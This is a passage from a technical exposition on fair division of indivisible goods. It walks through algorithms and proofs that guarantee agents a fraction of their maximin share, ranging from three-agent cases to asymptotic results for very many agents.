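A matching that meets the condition in step 3 is called envy-free.

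In the five-good example where plain divide-and-choose failed for three agents, agent 1 values a, b, c, d and e at 1, 3, 5, 6 and 9, and agents 2 and 3 both value them at 6, 1, 2, 6 and 3. The maximin shares are 7, 6 and 6. Each agent's target is 3/4 of their share, which is 5.25 for agent 1 and 4.5 for the others. Agent 1 divides the goods into {a, d}, {b, c} and {e}. The others value these bundles at 12, 3 and 3, so they accept only {a, d}. An envy-free matching cannot give {a, d} to agent 2, because agent 3 also accepts it and would be left unmatched. It can only give {b, c} or {e} to agent 1 and leave the other two unmatched for now.

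Suppose agent 1 takes {e}. Agent 2 then divides the rest into {a, b} and {c, d}, worth 7 and 8, and agent 3 would accept either. All three agents receive more than their full maximin shares.

### Why each round serves somebody

Hall's theorem states when a matching can serve every agent in a group: each subset W of the group must accept at least |W| different bundles between them. Write N(Z) for the bundles that at least one member of Z accepts, and call |Z| − |N(Z)| the shortfall of Z. Choose a set Z with the largest shortfall, or the empty set if no shortfall is positive, and let its members wait. If we add any set W of the other agents to Z, the shortfall can't grow, so

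$$|W|\ \le\ |N(W)\setminus N(Z)|.$$

This is Hall's condition for the agents outside Z and the bundles outside N(Z), so a matching can give everyone outside Z a bundle that nobody in Z accepts. The divider accepts all k bundles, so no set containing her has a positive shortfall, and she is among those served. At least one agent therefore leaves in every round, so the method ends after at most n rounds.

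The search for an envy-free matching starts with a matching that gives as many agents as possible a bundle they accept. It then goes from each unmatched agent to the bundles she accepts, from those bundles to the agents matched to them, from those agents to the other bundles they accept, and so on. The unmatched agents and all agents reached from them wait, and the others keep their bundles. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi prove that no envy-free matching serves more agents.

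Procaccia and Wang's original 2014 algorithm instead looked for the largest group, not including the divider, that accepts no more bundles than it has members. Trying every group takes exponential time; with 31 agents, there are about a billion groups. Amanatidis and colleagues used the path search instead, so their 2/3 − ε algorithm runs in polynomial time for any number of agents.

### What the waiting agents keep

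For the method to work, each waiting agent must also be able to divide the remaining goods. She values each bundle given away at less than her target, but its goods may come from many bundles of her MMS partition. Procaccia and Wang showed that a target of 2/3 of her share is always low enough for her to do this.

An agent's values can be normalized so that her MMS partition has n bundles, each worth exactly 1. Suppose ℓ bundles have been allocated, each worth less than 2/3 to her. Her partition has then lost items worth less than 2ℓ/3 in total, and she needs n − ℓ bundles worth at least 2/3 each. She keeps every bundle in her partition that is still worth at least 2/3 and merges the rest one after another, closing each merged bundle as soon as it reaches 2/3.

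If a merged bundle contains t damaged ones, it is worth less than 4/3, because it was below 2/3 before the last one came in, and that one added less than 2/3. Those t bundles have therefore lost more than t − 4/3, which is at least 2(t − 1)/3 because t is at least 2. So she loses more than 2/3 in value for each bundle by which the merger reduces her total. At the end, t damaged bundles may remain that are worth less than 2/3 together. They have lost more than t − 2/3, which is at least 2t/3 − 1/3. If she has L fewer bundles than at the start, then

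$$\frac23L-\frac13\ <\ \text{value lost}\ <\ \frac23\,\ell .$$

So L is less than ℓ + 1/2. Since it is a whole number, it is at most ℓ, and she has enough bundles.

The spare 1/3 allows a somewhat higher target λ. A fuller count shows that the worst case has 2ℓ + 1 damaged bundles, each just below λ. Two of them make each merged bundle, and one is left over, so she is one bundle short. This can happen only if (2ℓ + 1)(1 − λ) < ℓλ. Writing b for the number of damaged bundles, which is odd and at most n, the method is safe when

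$$\lambda\ \le\ \frac{2b}{3b-1}\quad\text{with } b \text{ the largest odd number up to } n .$$

With three or four agents, b is 3 and the guarantee is 6/8 = 3/4. With five or six agents, the guarantee falls to 5/7.

The following instance shows why three agents can't rely on more.

| Good | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Agents 2 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

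If the targets are 80% of the shares, agents 2 and 3 each need 3.2. Agent 1 divides the goods into {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, which the others value at 3, 6 and 3. They accept only {2, 3}, so agent 1 gets one of the other two bundles. If she takes {4, 5, 6}, three goods worth 3 each remain for two agents, and one of them gets only 3/4 of her share. If she takes {1}, the others can make bundles worth 4 and 5. The matching rule allows both choices, and the 7/8 guarantee for three agents comes partly from trying both.

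### Exchanging bundles along cycles of envy

Lipton and colleagues introduced the exchange method in 2004. It hands out goods one at a time, each to an agent whom nobody envies. If every agent is envied, we can move from any agent to someone who envies her, then to someone who envies that person, and so on. Some agent must eventually come up twice, which reveals a cycle in which each agent envies the next. Each agent in the cycle then takes the next agent's bundle.

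Such a rotation leaves the bundles intact and gives everyone in the cycle one she likes better. The number of bundles an agent prefers to her own therefore falls for everyone in the cycle and stays the same for everyone else, so after finitely many rotations there is an agent whom nobody envies.

For example, agent 1 values three goods at 5, 4 and 3, and agent 2 values them at 9, 4 and 3. Agent 1 receives the best good. Agent 2 gets the second good and, since nobody envies her, the third as well. Agent 1 now prefers agent 2's pair, worth 7 to her, and agent 2 prefers agent 1's single good, worth 9 to her, so they swap.

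This method guarantees no constant fraction of the share if it allocates the goods in a bad order. Suppose four identical agents divide three goods worth 4 and four goods worth 1, so each has a share of 4. If the method allocates the small goods first, each agent gets one, and three agents then get a large good each. The fourth gets only 1, a quarter of her share. If it allocates the large goods first, the fourth agent gets all four small goods, which make up her full share.

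Barman and Krishnamurthy therefore sort the instance and hand out the goods from best to worst. They prove that every agent then receives at least 2n/(3n − 1) of her share by comparing the sums of the most valuable bundles in different partitions. The proof below is shorter because it uses the reductions {1} and {k, k + 1}.

Assume that no agent values two goods equally, which tiny changes to the values can ensure. Scale agent a's values so that her share is 1, and suppose she ends with less than α = 2n/(3n − 1). The value of her bundle never falls, so it is below α throughout. She therefore envies anyone who holds a bundle worth α or more to her, and that bundle receives no more goods.

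The first n goods go to n different agents, because agents without a good envy those who have one, and no one envies an agent with nothing. If agent a values one of these goods at α or more, that good remains a bundle by itself. Removing this bundle and its owner is the reduction {1}, so a's maximin share among the remaining agents is still at least 1.

Good n + 1 joins good n, because the agent with good n envies everyone else and nobody envies her. If agent a values this pair at α or more, the pair is complete. Setting it aside is the reduction {k, k + 1}, where k is the number of agents not yet set aside. Good n + 2 then joins good n − 1 for the same reason. This continues until a pair is worth less than α to a or the goods run out.

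Let k now be the number of agents left, including a. Among the goods left, each is worth less than α to her, and each good after rank k is worth less than α/2. Every remaining bundle contains exactly one of the best k goods. If it has no other good, it is worth less than α. Otherwise, she did not envy it just before its last good arrived, so it was worth less than α, and that good added less than α/2. Her own bundle is worth less than α. Since all the remaining goods are worth at least k to her,

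$$k\ <\ \alpha+(k-1)\frac{3\alpha}{2}=\frac{\alpha(3k-1)}{2}.$$

This would make α larger than 2k/(3k − 1), which is at least 2n/(3n − 1), because k is at most n. That contradicts the choice of α.

In effect, the exchange method performs the two reductions without knowing anyone's share. The shares and the number α appear only in the proof.

Kurokawa and colleagues also used exchange in the journal version of *Fair Enough*, with a proof unrelated to Procaccia and Wang's from 2014. Their method needs the shares but does not sort the instance. It first gives out single goods that reach an agent's target. If only two agents remain, they use divide-and-choose. Otherwise, the remaining agents pick one good each in a fixed order, then a second each in reverse order. If an agent's second pick and two unclaimed goods reach her target, she leaves with those three, and the others return their goods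 and pick again. Once no agent can leave this way, the method allocates the unclaimed goods by exchange.

This keeps the exact ratio of the matching method, which is slightly better than Barman and Krishnamurthy's when n is even.

| Agents | Kurokawa and colleagues | Barman and Krishnamurthy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 6 | 0.714 | 0.706 |
| 10 | 0.692 | 0.690 |

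### Envy that disappears with one good

An allocation is envy-free up to one good (EF1) if an agent who envies another would stop doing so after some single good was removed from the other's bundle. The exchange method's allocation is EF1 for the goods it allocates, because nobody envied a bundle just before its last good was added, and no agent's value for their own bundle has fallen since. On an ordered instance, the last good added to a bundle is also its least valuable, so removing any good from the bundle is enough to end the envy.

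Bag filling gives no comparable protection, because its proofs limit a bag's value only for agents who are still waiting. An agent who has already left may value a later bag several times as much as her own.

However, an allocation can stop being EF1 when agents exchange their ranks for real goods. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value goods e and f at 20 each and a, b, c and d at 1 each. Agents 3 and 4 value a, b and c at 10 each, d at 9, and e and f at 0. On the ordered instance, the first three agents receive ranks 1, 2 and 3, and agent 4 receives ranks 4, 5 and 6, which agent 3 values at 9. In the picking stage, agents 1 and 2 choose e and f, agent 3 chooses a, and agent 4 gets b, c and d. Agent 3 values her own bundle at 10, which is above her maximin share of 9, but she values agent 4's bundle at 29, and at 19 even without its best good.

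Getting both properties for the real goods therefore requires a different procedure. Akrami and Rathi (2024), in *Achieving Maximin Share and EFX/EF1 Guarantees Simultaneously*, proved that an EF1 allocation can also give every agent 2/3 of her share. They first build a partial allocation, then hand out the remaining goods by exchange. This second stage turns any partial EF1 allocation into a complete one without lowering anyone's value, and *Improved Approximation Guarantees for Groupwise Maximin Share Fairness* (2026) uses it the same way.

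### Choosing between these methods and bag filling

Exchange on an ordered instance is the easiest way to guarantee each agent 2/3 of her maximin share, since it only requires sorting values, comparing bundles and looking for cycles. The bag filling described earlier needs a target for each agent, although Garg and colleagues replaced the shares with rescaled totals for the 2/3 guarantee. Dividing and matching requires the most work from the agents, because every divider has to find a good partition, but it lets agents choose different guarantees. Aigner-Horev and Segal-Halevi show that one agent can aim for 2/3 of her maximin share while another aims for a full share computed over 2n − 2 bundles, because each agent's target only has to satisfy conditions on her own values.

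Since 2018, the best guarantees for general n have come mainly from combining bag filling with reductions, although the 2018 proof of 3/4 also used a matching step. The six-good instance shows what reductions add. Agents 2 and 3 reject {4, 5, 6}, but removing it still damages all three bundles of their MMS partitions. The reduction {k, k + 1} would have avoided this by giving goods 3 and 4 to agent 2, who values them at 4. The other two agents can then get their full shares by divide-and-choose.

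Longer reductions place limits on later goods, and bag filling can also use these limits to choose the starting goods and decide who has priority. The exchange method allows fewer such choices because it must give each good to an agent whom nobody envies. Kurokawa and colleagues added a test for bundles of three goods, but their general guarantee remained close to 2/3.

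## Three or four agents: 7/8, 8/9, 11/12 and 4/5

With only three or four agents, it is possible to guarantee each agent more than 7/9 of their maximin share. If two agents want the same bundle from the first agent's division, one of them can divide part of the goods again. Three or four agents can disagree in only a few ways, so a proof can check each case. The best guarantees so far are 11/12 for three agents and 4/5 for four.

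### The 7/8 algorithm for three agents

Amanatidis and colleagues added a second division to the dividing method. We scale each agent's maximin share to 1, and an agent accepts any bundle she values at 7/8 or more.

1. If an agent accepts a single good, she takes it and leaves. The other two use divide-and-choose.
2. Otherwise, agent 1 divides the goods into an MMS partition.
3. If agents 2 and 3 accept different bundles, each takes one, and agent 1 gets the third.
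4. If not, agents 2 and 3 both accept the same single bundle. Call it $A_1$ and the other two $A_2$ and $A_3$. Agent 2 finds the most even division of $A_1\cup A_2$ into two bundles, does the same for $A_1\cup A_3$, and keeps the division whose worse bundle she values more.
5. Agent 3 takes the bundle she prefers from that division, agent 2 takes the other, and agent 1 gets whichever of $A_2$ and $A_3$ agent 2 left out.

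When the algorithm reaches step 5, only agent 2 can get less than her full share. Agent 1 gets her full share, and so does agent 3, because she rejected the bundle that agent 1 takes. The other goods are therefore worth more than 3 − 7/8 = 17/8 to her, and the better of the two remaining bundles is worth more than 1.

The following instance reaches step 5.

| Good | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | Share | 7/8 of share |
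|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Agent 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Agent 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 10 | 8.75 |

No agent accepts any good on its own. Agent 1 makes the bundles {a, b}, {c, d} and {e, f, g}, worth 12 each to her. Agent 2 values them at 12, 6 and 6, and agent 3 at 15, 8 and 7, so both accept only {a, b}. If agent 1 took {e, f, g}, agent 2 would have to divide three goods worth 6 each and one worth 0, so her worse bundle would be worth 6 at best, or 3/4 of her share. If agent 1 takes {c, d}, agent 2 can make {a, f} and {b, e, g}, worth 8 and 10 to her, and she keeps this division. Agent 3 takes {b, e, g}, worth 12 to her, and agent 2 gets {a, f}, so everyone gets at least a full share.

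### Why one of the two divisions works

Let $Q_1, Q_2, Q_3$ be agent 2's MMS partition, normalized so that each bundle is worth 1 to her. In their proof, Amanatidis and colleagues consider how much of each $Q_i$ lies in $A_3$.

Suppose first that, for some $i$, the goods in both $Q_i$ and $A_3$ are worth at most 1/8. Then agent 1 can take $A_3$, which leaves goods worth at least 7/8 in $Q_i$ and goods worth more than 2 − 7/8 = 9/8 in the other two bundles together.

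Now suppose that $A_3$ contains more than 1/8 of every $Q_i$, as in the example, where each of agent 2's bundles contains one of e, f and g. In this case, agent 1 can take $A_2$. Let $F_1, F_2, F_3$ be the parts of $A_3$ in the three bundles, from least to most valuable, and let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the most even division of $A_1$, with $C_1$ the more valuable. One of these divisions gives agent 2 two bundles worth at least 7/8:

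- If $C_1$ is worth 7/8 or more, she separates it from everything else. Because of step 1, no good is worth 7/8, which ensures that $C_2$ and $A_3$ together are worth enough.
- If $C_2\cup F_3$ is worth 7/8 or more, she separates that instead.
- If neither is, she makes $C_1\cup F_1$ and $C_2\cup F_2\cup F_3$.

To check the last division, suppose $C_1\cup F_1$ were worth less than 7/8. The other bundle would then be worth more than 17/8 − 7/8 = 10/8. Since $C_2\cup F_3$ is worth less than 7/8, $F_2$ and $F_3$ would each have to be worth more than 3/8. That would make $A_3$ worth more than 1/8 + 3/8 + 3/8 = 7/8, but agent 2 rejected it. A similar contradiction arises if the second bundle is worth less than 7/8.

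### The same algorithm guarantees 9/10

Gourvès and Monnot improved the analysis of this algorithm and raised the guarantee to 8/9. They also found an instance on which it achieves no more than 11/12. Feige and Norkin showed in *Improved maximin fair allocation of indivisible items to three agents* that its exact ratio is 9/10, by having a computer solve an optimization problem with one variable for each of the nine intersections of an $A$ bundle and a $Q$ bundle.

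There is also a short proof by hand, which treats $A_2$ and $A_3$ alike and doesn't need step 1. Scale agent 2's share to 10, so that she accepts any bundle worth at least 9. Let $x_i$, $y_i$ and $z_i$ be her values for the parts of $Q_i$ in $A_1$, $A_2$ and $A_3$. Then $x_i+y_i+z_i=10$ for each $i$. Since she rejected $A_2$ and $A_3$, the three $y_i$ sum to less than 9, and so do the three $z_i$.

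If some $z_i$ is at most 1, agent 1 takes $A_3$ and the argument from the 7/8 proof applies again. If some $y_i$ is at most 1, agent 1 takes $A_2$ instead. From here on, we can therefore assume that every $y_i$ and $z_i$ is greater than 1.

At least one y and at least one z are below 3. Suppose we can find $y_a\le 3$ and $z_b\le 3$ in different bundles of her partition. If $z_b\le y_a+1$, agent 1 takes $A_3$, and agent 2 adds the part worth $y_a$ to what remains of $Q_b$. Her two bundles are then worth

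$$10-z_b+y_a\ \ge\ 9\qquad\text{and more than}\qquad 11+z_b-y_a\ >\ 9.$$

If $z_b>y_a+1$, the same argument works with $A_2$ and $A_3$ exchanged.

Otherwise, the only small y and the only small z lie in the same bundle, say $Q_1$, and $y_2,y_3,z_2,z_3$ are all greater than 3. Agent 1 takes $A_3$, which leaves goods worth more than 21. There are two possibilities:

- One of $x_2$ and $x_3$ is at most 3. Say it is $x_3$. Agent 2 separates the parts worth $x_1$ and $x_2$ from the rest. Since $x_1<8$ and $x_2<4$, they total less than 12, which leaves more than 9. The rest is worth less than 9 + 3 = 12, so the first bundle is also worth more than 9.
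- Both are greater than 3. Then $x_2+y_2+y_3>9$, and the other bundle is worth $x_1+y_1+x_3=10-z_1+x_3>10$, because $z_1<3$.

Feige and Norkin's example shows that the algorithm can't guarantee more. Agents 2 and 3 have identical values, and each entry below is a single good.

| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q_1$ | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| $Q_2$ | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| $Q_3$ | 0 | 3 | 7 |

Each of these two agents has a share of 10. Whether agent 1 takes $A_2$ or $A_3$, goods worth 21 remain, so two full shares would require bundles worth 10 and 11. If agent 1 takes $A_3$, every remaining value is a multiple of 3. If agent 1 takes $A_2$, the remaining values are 6, 6, 7, 1 and 1. Neither set of goods can be split into 10 and 11, so one agent gets at most 9. If agent 2 were the divider instead, agent 1 could choose first among $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$, and everyone would get a full share.

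### Nine pieces and the 11/12 guarantee

The 11/12 algorithm starts with the MMS partitions of agents 1 and 2, whose bundles intersect in at most nine pieces. It tries every way to give these pieces to the three agents, at most $3^9$ = 19,683 in total, and keeps the best. Feige and Norkin proved that one of these allocations always gives agents 1 and 2 at least 11/12 of their maximin shares and agent 3 her full proportional share. Any of the three agents can be chosen in advance as agent 3.

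The proof is a search for the worst possible instance. Scale the values so that the maximin shares of agents 1 and 2 and the proportional share of agent 3 all equal z + 1. Suppose every allocation of the pieces fails, meaning that agent 1 or 2 gets at most z or agent 3 gets less than z + 1. The unknowns are z and the three agents' values for the nine pieces. For each bundle and each agent, a yes-or-no variable indicates whether the bundle is too small for her. Once these variables are fixed, all the conditions are linear inequalities, which leaves finitely many linear programs to solve. The worst ratio is z/(z + 1) for the smallest z that any of them permits.

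The full program has about 1,500 yes-or-no variables and 20,000 constraints, so Feige and Norkin reduced it by hand. If different bundles from agent 1's partition satisfy agents 2 and 3, the proof is done, so they assumed that two of its bundles satisfy neither. The same holds for agent 2's partition. They then kept only the allocations in which agent 1 or agent 2 receives one of these bundles from her own partition, which gives 192 constraints. Leaving out constraints can only lower the smallest z, so the bound remains valid. They also proved that a small fixed gap could replace the strict inequality for agent 3, because the solver doesn't accept strict inequalities. A public online solver took about 70 seconds to find that the smallest z is 11, which gives 11/12.

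The following example, with their values multiplied by three, shows that this particular promise can't be improved.

| Good | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 22 | 20 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Agent 2 | 18 | 18 | 30 | 3 | 3 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Agent 3 | 22 | 22 | 31 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 11 | 11 |

Agents 1 and 2 have maximin shares of 36, and agent 3 has a proportional share of 36. In every allocation, at least one agent gets 33 or less. But agent 3's maximin share is only 33, and all three agents get their full maximin shares when agent 1 receives {a, d, g}, agent 2 receives {c, e, f} and agent 3 receives {b, h}. The example therefore limits algorithms that promise agent 3 a proportional share, but not the maximin-share guarantee itself.

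Improving on 11/12 this way would require agent 3's partition as well, which cuts the goods into up to 27 pieces. Feige and Norkin show that 27 pieces would be enough to find the exact best ratio for three agents. Replacing each piece with a single good of the same value leaves every agent's share unchanged, and any allocation of the new goods is also an allocation of the pieces, so no three-agent instance is worse than the worst one with 27 goods. The corresponding program is finite but would have about 400 million yes-or-no variables. For now, the best ratio is known only to lie between 11/12 and 39/40.

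### A lottery that is proportional on average

In the 9/10 algorithm, only the agent who divides second can get less than her maximin share. *Near-Optimal Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness for Few Agents* (Babaioff and Frosh, 2026) uses a lottery to share this risk among the agents. The lottery chooses among six equally likely allocations, one for each way to assign the roles of divider, subdivider and chooser. In every allocation, the divider gets at least her maximin share, the chooser at least her proportional share, and the subdivider at least 9/10 of her maximin share. The subdivider also never envies another agent once any single good is removed from that agent's bundle.

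Each agent is the divider in two of the six allocations. The other four form two pairs, one for each other divider, and each pair gives her bundles worth at least $v_i(M)-\mathrm{MMS}_i$ in total. Her average is therefore at least

$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{MMS}_i+2\,\big(v_i(M)-\mathrm{MMS}_i\big)}{6}=\frac{v_i(M)}{3},$$

which is her proportional share. Without a lottery, no method can promise this to everyone. The lottery costs a little in the worst case, since each outcome guarantees 9/10 instead of 11/12.

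### Four agents and 4/5

*Fair Allocation of Indivisible Goods* applies a second division to four agents. An agent now accepts a bundle worth at least 4/5 of her share. If anyone accepts a single good, she takes it, and the other three can use a procedure for three agents. Otherwise, agent 1 divides the goods into an MMS partition with four bundles. Agent 2 picks three of these bundles and redivides their goods into three bundles that she accepts.

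Let X be the bundle she leaves alone. The goods in the three new bundles are worth at least 3 to agent 1, so she accepts at least one of them, which we call Y. Agent 1 then accepts X and Y, and agent 2 accepts Y and the other two new bundles, Z and T. If agents 3 and 4 can take different bundles that they accept, including Z or T, agents 1 and 2 can share the remaining two. This fails in only two cases:

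- Agents 3 and 4 accept nothing except X and Y. Agent 1 then divides X, Y and one of Z and T again, into three bundles that she accepts, and agent 2 takes the bundle left out.
- Agents 3 and 4 both accept only Z, or both accept only T. Agent 1 then takes X, and agent 2 accepts all three remaining bundles.

In both cases, three bundles remain for three agents. One agent accepts all of them. Agents 3 and 4 rejected the removed bundle, so each values the remaining goods at more than 4 − 4/5 = 16/5. If agent 3 accepts two of the bundles, agent 4 can take one she accepts, agent 3 can take another that she accepts, and the agent who accepts all three can take the last. If agent 3 accepts only one, that bundle is worth more than 8/5 to her. Since no single good is worth 4/5 to her, she can keep part of the bundle worth between 4/5 and 8/5 and move the rest to another bundle, which is then also worth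 at least 4/5 to her. The agent who accepted all three still accepts the two bundles that lost nothing. Agent 4 accepts at least one of the three, and whichever she takes, the other two agents can each have a bundle they accept.

The hardest part is proving that agent 2 can always make her three bundles. If she accepts three of agent 1's bundles, she already has them. If she accepts only one, she can move goods out of it until she accepts two. The remaining case is that she accepts exactly two. She then removes goods from both until neither can lose another good and stay acceptable, and adds what she removed to the better of the two rejected bundles. If that bundle is now worth at least 4/5 to her, she has three acceptable bundles.

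If it doesn't, the two trimmed bundles are worth more than 12/5 together, so one of them is worth more than 6/5. Removing any good from that bundle would bring it below 4/5, so each of its goods is worth more than 2/5. It therefore contains exactly two goods, and the better one is worth more than 3/5. Agent 2 tries to make two bundles worth at least 4/5 each by combining the better good with something small from the enlarged rejected bundle, and the other good with the rest of that bundle. This fails only if the enlarged bundle consists of one large good and other goods worth less than 1/5 in total.

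In that case, she returns to her own MMS partition, drops the bundle that contains the large good, and removes the scraps from the other three. Each of these three is still worth more than 4/5, and none contains a good from the better rejected bundle. She can therefore leave that bundle out and divide the goods in agent 1's other three bundles.

For example, suppose agent 2 values the goods in agent 1's four bundles at {7, 0}, {3, 2, 2}, {7, 6} and {7, 6}. Her share is 9, so she needs 7.2 and rejects the first two. If she leaves out {3, 2, 2}, she has only five goods of positive value for three bundles, so one bundle contains at most one of them and is worth at most 7. If she leaves out {7, 0}, she can make {7, 3}, {7, 2} and {6, 6, 2}, worth 10, 9 and 14.

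*1-out-of-5 Maximin-Share Allocations Always Exist for Four Agents* (Schwerdtfeger, 2026) proves a different kind of guarantee, in which all four agents can get the full maximin share they would have if they divided the goods into five bundles instead of four.

### Many agents with few types of valuation

A large group can also be simpler than it looks if its members fall into a few types with similar needs, as the users of a shared office might. If all agents but one have the same valuation, everyone can get a full share, because the exception can choose first from the others' common MMS partition. Full shares can be impossible once there are two types with at least two agents each.

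*Improved MMS Approximations for Few Agent Types* (Shahkar and Garg, 2025) proves guarantees for any number of agents: 4/5 when there are two types of agents and 16/21 ≈ 0.762 when there are three. Both exceeded the general guarantee at the time, but only 4/5 exceeds the present one of 7/9.

The method starts from the MMS partition of the larger type. After ordering, reductions and normalization, let n be the number of agents left, and call the best n goods large. The algorithm changes the partition until every bundle contains exactly one large good and is worth at least 4/5 to the larger type. If a bundle has several large goods, the algorithm leaves the best one in place and swaps the others for the most valuable goods in bundles without a large good. If the bundle is then worth less than 4/5, the algorithm uses bag filling to bring it back up to 4/5 with ordinary goods from the bundles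 that received the large ones.

With two types of agents, those of the larger type take the bundles that agents of the smaller type value least. If the smaller type's agents accept all the remaining bundles, each takes one. Otherwise, the algorithm pools the remaining goods, starts a separate bag with each large good, and fills the bags for the smaller type's agents.

To see that the goods don't run out, let $n_1$ and $n_2$ be the numbers of agents of the larger and smaller type, and let α = 4/5. If the smaller type rejects any remaining bundle, it values every bundle already taken at less than α. As in the earlier bag-filling proofs, each filled bag is worth less than 3α/2. All these bundles together are then worth less than

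$$\alpha n_1+\frac{3\alpha}{2}\,n_2\ \le\ \frac{5\alpha}{4}\,n=n$$

to the smaller type, because $n_1$ is at least half of n. The goods are worth n in total, so there are enough for everyone.

With three types, the two smaller ones may disagree about which bundles to give up. Shahkar and Garg sort the bundles into four classes by which of these two types accept them, and compare the size of each class with the number of agents. In the hardest case, the bundles that neither type accepts outnumber the agents of the largest type. The largest type then takes its bundles from that class, and the algorithm pools the remaining goods. It pairs large goods with medium ones (ranked n + 1 to 2n), trying to keep each pair worth at most 1 to both smaller types, and then completes the bags. The number of classes doubles with each additional type, and Shahkar and Garg stopped at three types because the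 case analysis becomes too intricate.

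## Very many agents: guarantees that approach the full share

Very large groups, like groups of three or four, allow guarantees above 7/9, but for a different reason. After a little rounding, an agent could want only a limited number of kinds of bundle, so in a large enough group many agents want the same kind.

In November 2026, two groups independently proved that for every ε > 0 there is a number $n_\varepsilon$ such that every instance with at least $n_\varepsilon$ agents has a (1 − ε)-MMS allocation, however many goods there are. The best possible ratio $\alpha_n$ therefore tends to 1 as n grows. It stays below 1 for large n because some instances allow no more than 1 − c/(log n)².

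Feige and Grinberg (2026) had stated the theorem as a conjecture at the start of that month, in *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, and wrote that they had no strong belief either way. They found a proof within days. Lin and colleagues proved it independently, and the two groups posted their papers on the same day, three weeks after the conjecture. The proofs share most of their tools and differ mainly in how they allocate goods to the last few agents.

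### When every good is small

Suppose the instance is ordered and normalized, so that each agent has an MMS partition into n bundles worth exactly 1 to her. If no agent values any good at more than δ, bag filling guarantees everyone 1 − δ. An even simpler method is to deal the goods out in order, like cards. Each good an agent receives is worth at least as much to her as any of the next n − 1 goods, so her bundle falls short of 1, an equal share of the total, by at most the value of one good.

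This works for any number of agents, but it fails when goods are large, and adding agents doesn't help. Let n be even, and let every agent value n/2 goods at 1 and n goods at 1/2. Dealing gives the first n/2 agents one good of each kind, worth 1.5 in total, and everyone else a single good worth 1/2.

These agents are identical, so they could each take one bundle of an MMS partition. Instances are hard when the agents' partitions combine the large goods differently, because giving away a bundle from one agent's partition can then remove large goods from several bundles in another's. Getting a slightly worse small good barely lowers an agent's value, but a single large good may be worth half her share.

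### Bundles as requests

For a given whole number q, a good is large for an agent if she values it at 1/q or more. In their first paper, Feige and Grinberg round the values of large goods down to multiples of 1/q². A bundle worth 1 contains at most q large goods, so rounding lowers its value by at most q · 1/q² = 1/q. With q = 20, the bundle loses at most 5% of its value, and a large good has only 381 possible rounded values. The number of ways to combine such values in a bundle depends on q but not on n.

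Because the instance is ordered, an agent can accept any better good in place of one in her chosen bundle, or any worse good with the same rounded value. Each good in her bundle therefore becomes a request with a deadline, which is the last rank she would accept.

Suppose three agents choose the bundles {1, 4}, {2, 4} and {3, 4} from six goods. If each of them gives goods 4, 5 and 6 the same rounded value, the deadlines are 1, 2, 3, 6, 6 and 6, and the allocation {1, 4}, {2, 5}, {3, 6} satisfies everyone. If they all value good 4 above good 5, all six requests are due by rank 4, but goods 1 to 4 can fill only four of them.

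In general, distinct goods can meet all the requests exactly when, for every rank j, at most j requests have a deadline of j or earlier. This is Hall's condition for an ordered instance. It is necessary because only j goods have rank j or earlier. It is sufficient because we can sort the requests by deadline and give the r-th request the good ranked r. If that request has deadline d, at least r requests have a deadline of d or earlier, so r is at most d and the good meets the request.

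### Choosing one bundle for almost everyone

We must still choose a bundle for each agent so that the requests satisfy Hall's condition. An easy fractional choice is to have each agent put weight 1/n on every bundle in her MMS partition. Her n bundles contain each good once, so her requests for the best j goods have total weight j/n, and those of all n agents have total weight j, which is exactly the limit.

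Turning these weights into whole bundles requires rounding a linear program. A linear program always has an optimal corner solution, in which the number of nonzero variables is at most the number of constraints. This program has one constraint per rank, which is far too many for this bound to help. The method therefore enforces the limits only at some ranks, called checkpoints, and works in rounds.

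The version of Lin and colleagues runs as follows. Suppose F weights are still strictly between 0 and 1.

1. Reduce each of these weights slightly. This leaves some room below the limit at every rank.
2. Choose at most F/4 checkpoints, close enough together that the load between them can't grow by more than the room just created.
3. Move to a corner solution that respects the limits at the checkpoints and keeps the weights that are already 0 or 1.

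Let F′ be the number of fractional weights afterwards. Only two kinds of constraint can hold them in place: the checkpoint limits, of which there are at most F/4, and the conditions that an agent's weights add up to 1. If such a condition involves one fractional weight, it involves at least two, so there are at most F′/2 of these. Therefore

$$F'\le \frac F4+\frac{F'}{2},\qquad\text{so}\qquad F'\le\frac F2 .$$

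The number of fractional weights halves in each round, so O(log n) rounds are enough. Each round's reductions remove a total weight of O(log n). At the end, all but O(log² n) agents have one whole bundle, and the rest have none. The bound of Lin and colleagues is R = 768L², where $L=\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$. For a billion agents, R is 691,200, or less than 0.1% of them.

The same technique shows that every agent can get the full share computed over n + O(log² n) bundles instead of n. With n bundles, the main obstacle is the few agents left with nothing, because the others may already have taken all the valuable goods.

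### With a few spare agents

The first theorem of Feige and Grinberg avoids this obstacle by giving the guarantee to only some of the agents. For every ε > 0 and ρ < 1, if n is large enough, then among any (1 + ε)n agents there are n who can each receive at least ρ times their maximin share, computed with n bundles.

In the proof, we first use rounding to serve almost n agents, keeping a reserve of unserved agents. Within the reserve, we find a large class of agents whose rounded values change at nearly the same ranks, so a bundle that suits one of them suits them all. We choose one member of the class as the supplier and use the bundles in her MMS partition to serve the others. Let A be the set of agents served so far, with |A| < n. If the class has at least |A| + 1 members, we can replace all of A with |A| + 1 of them, each receiving one of the supplier's bundles, but the class may be smaller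 than that.

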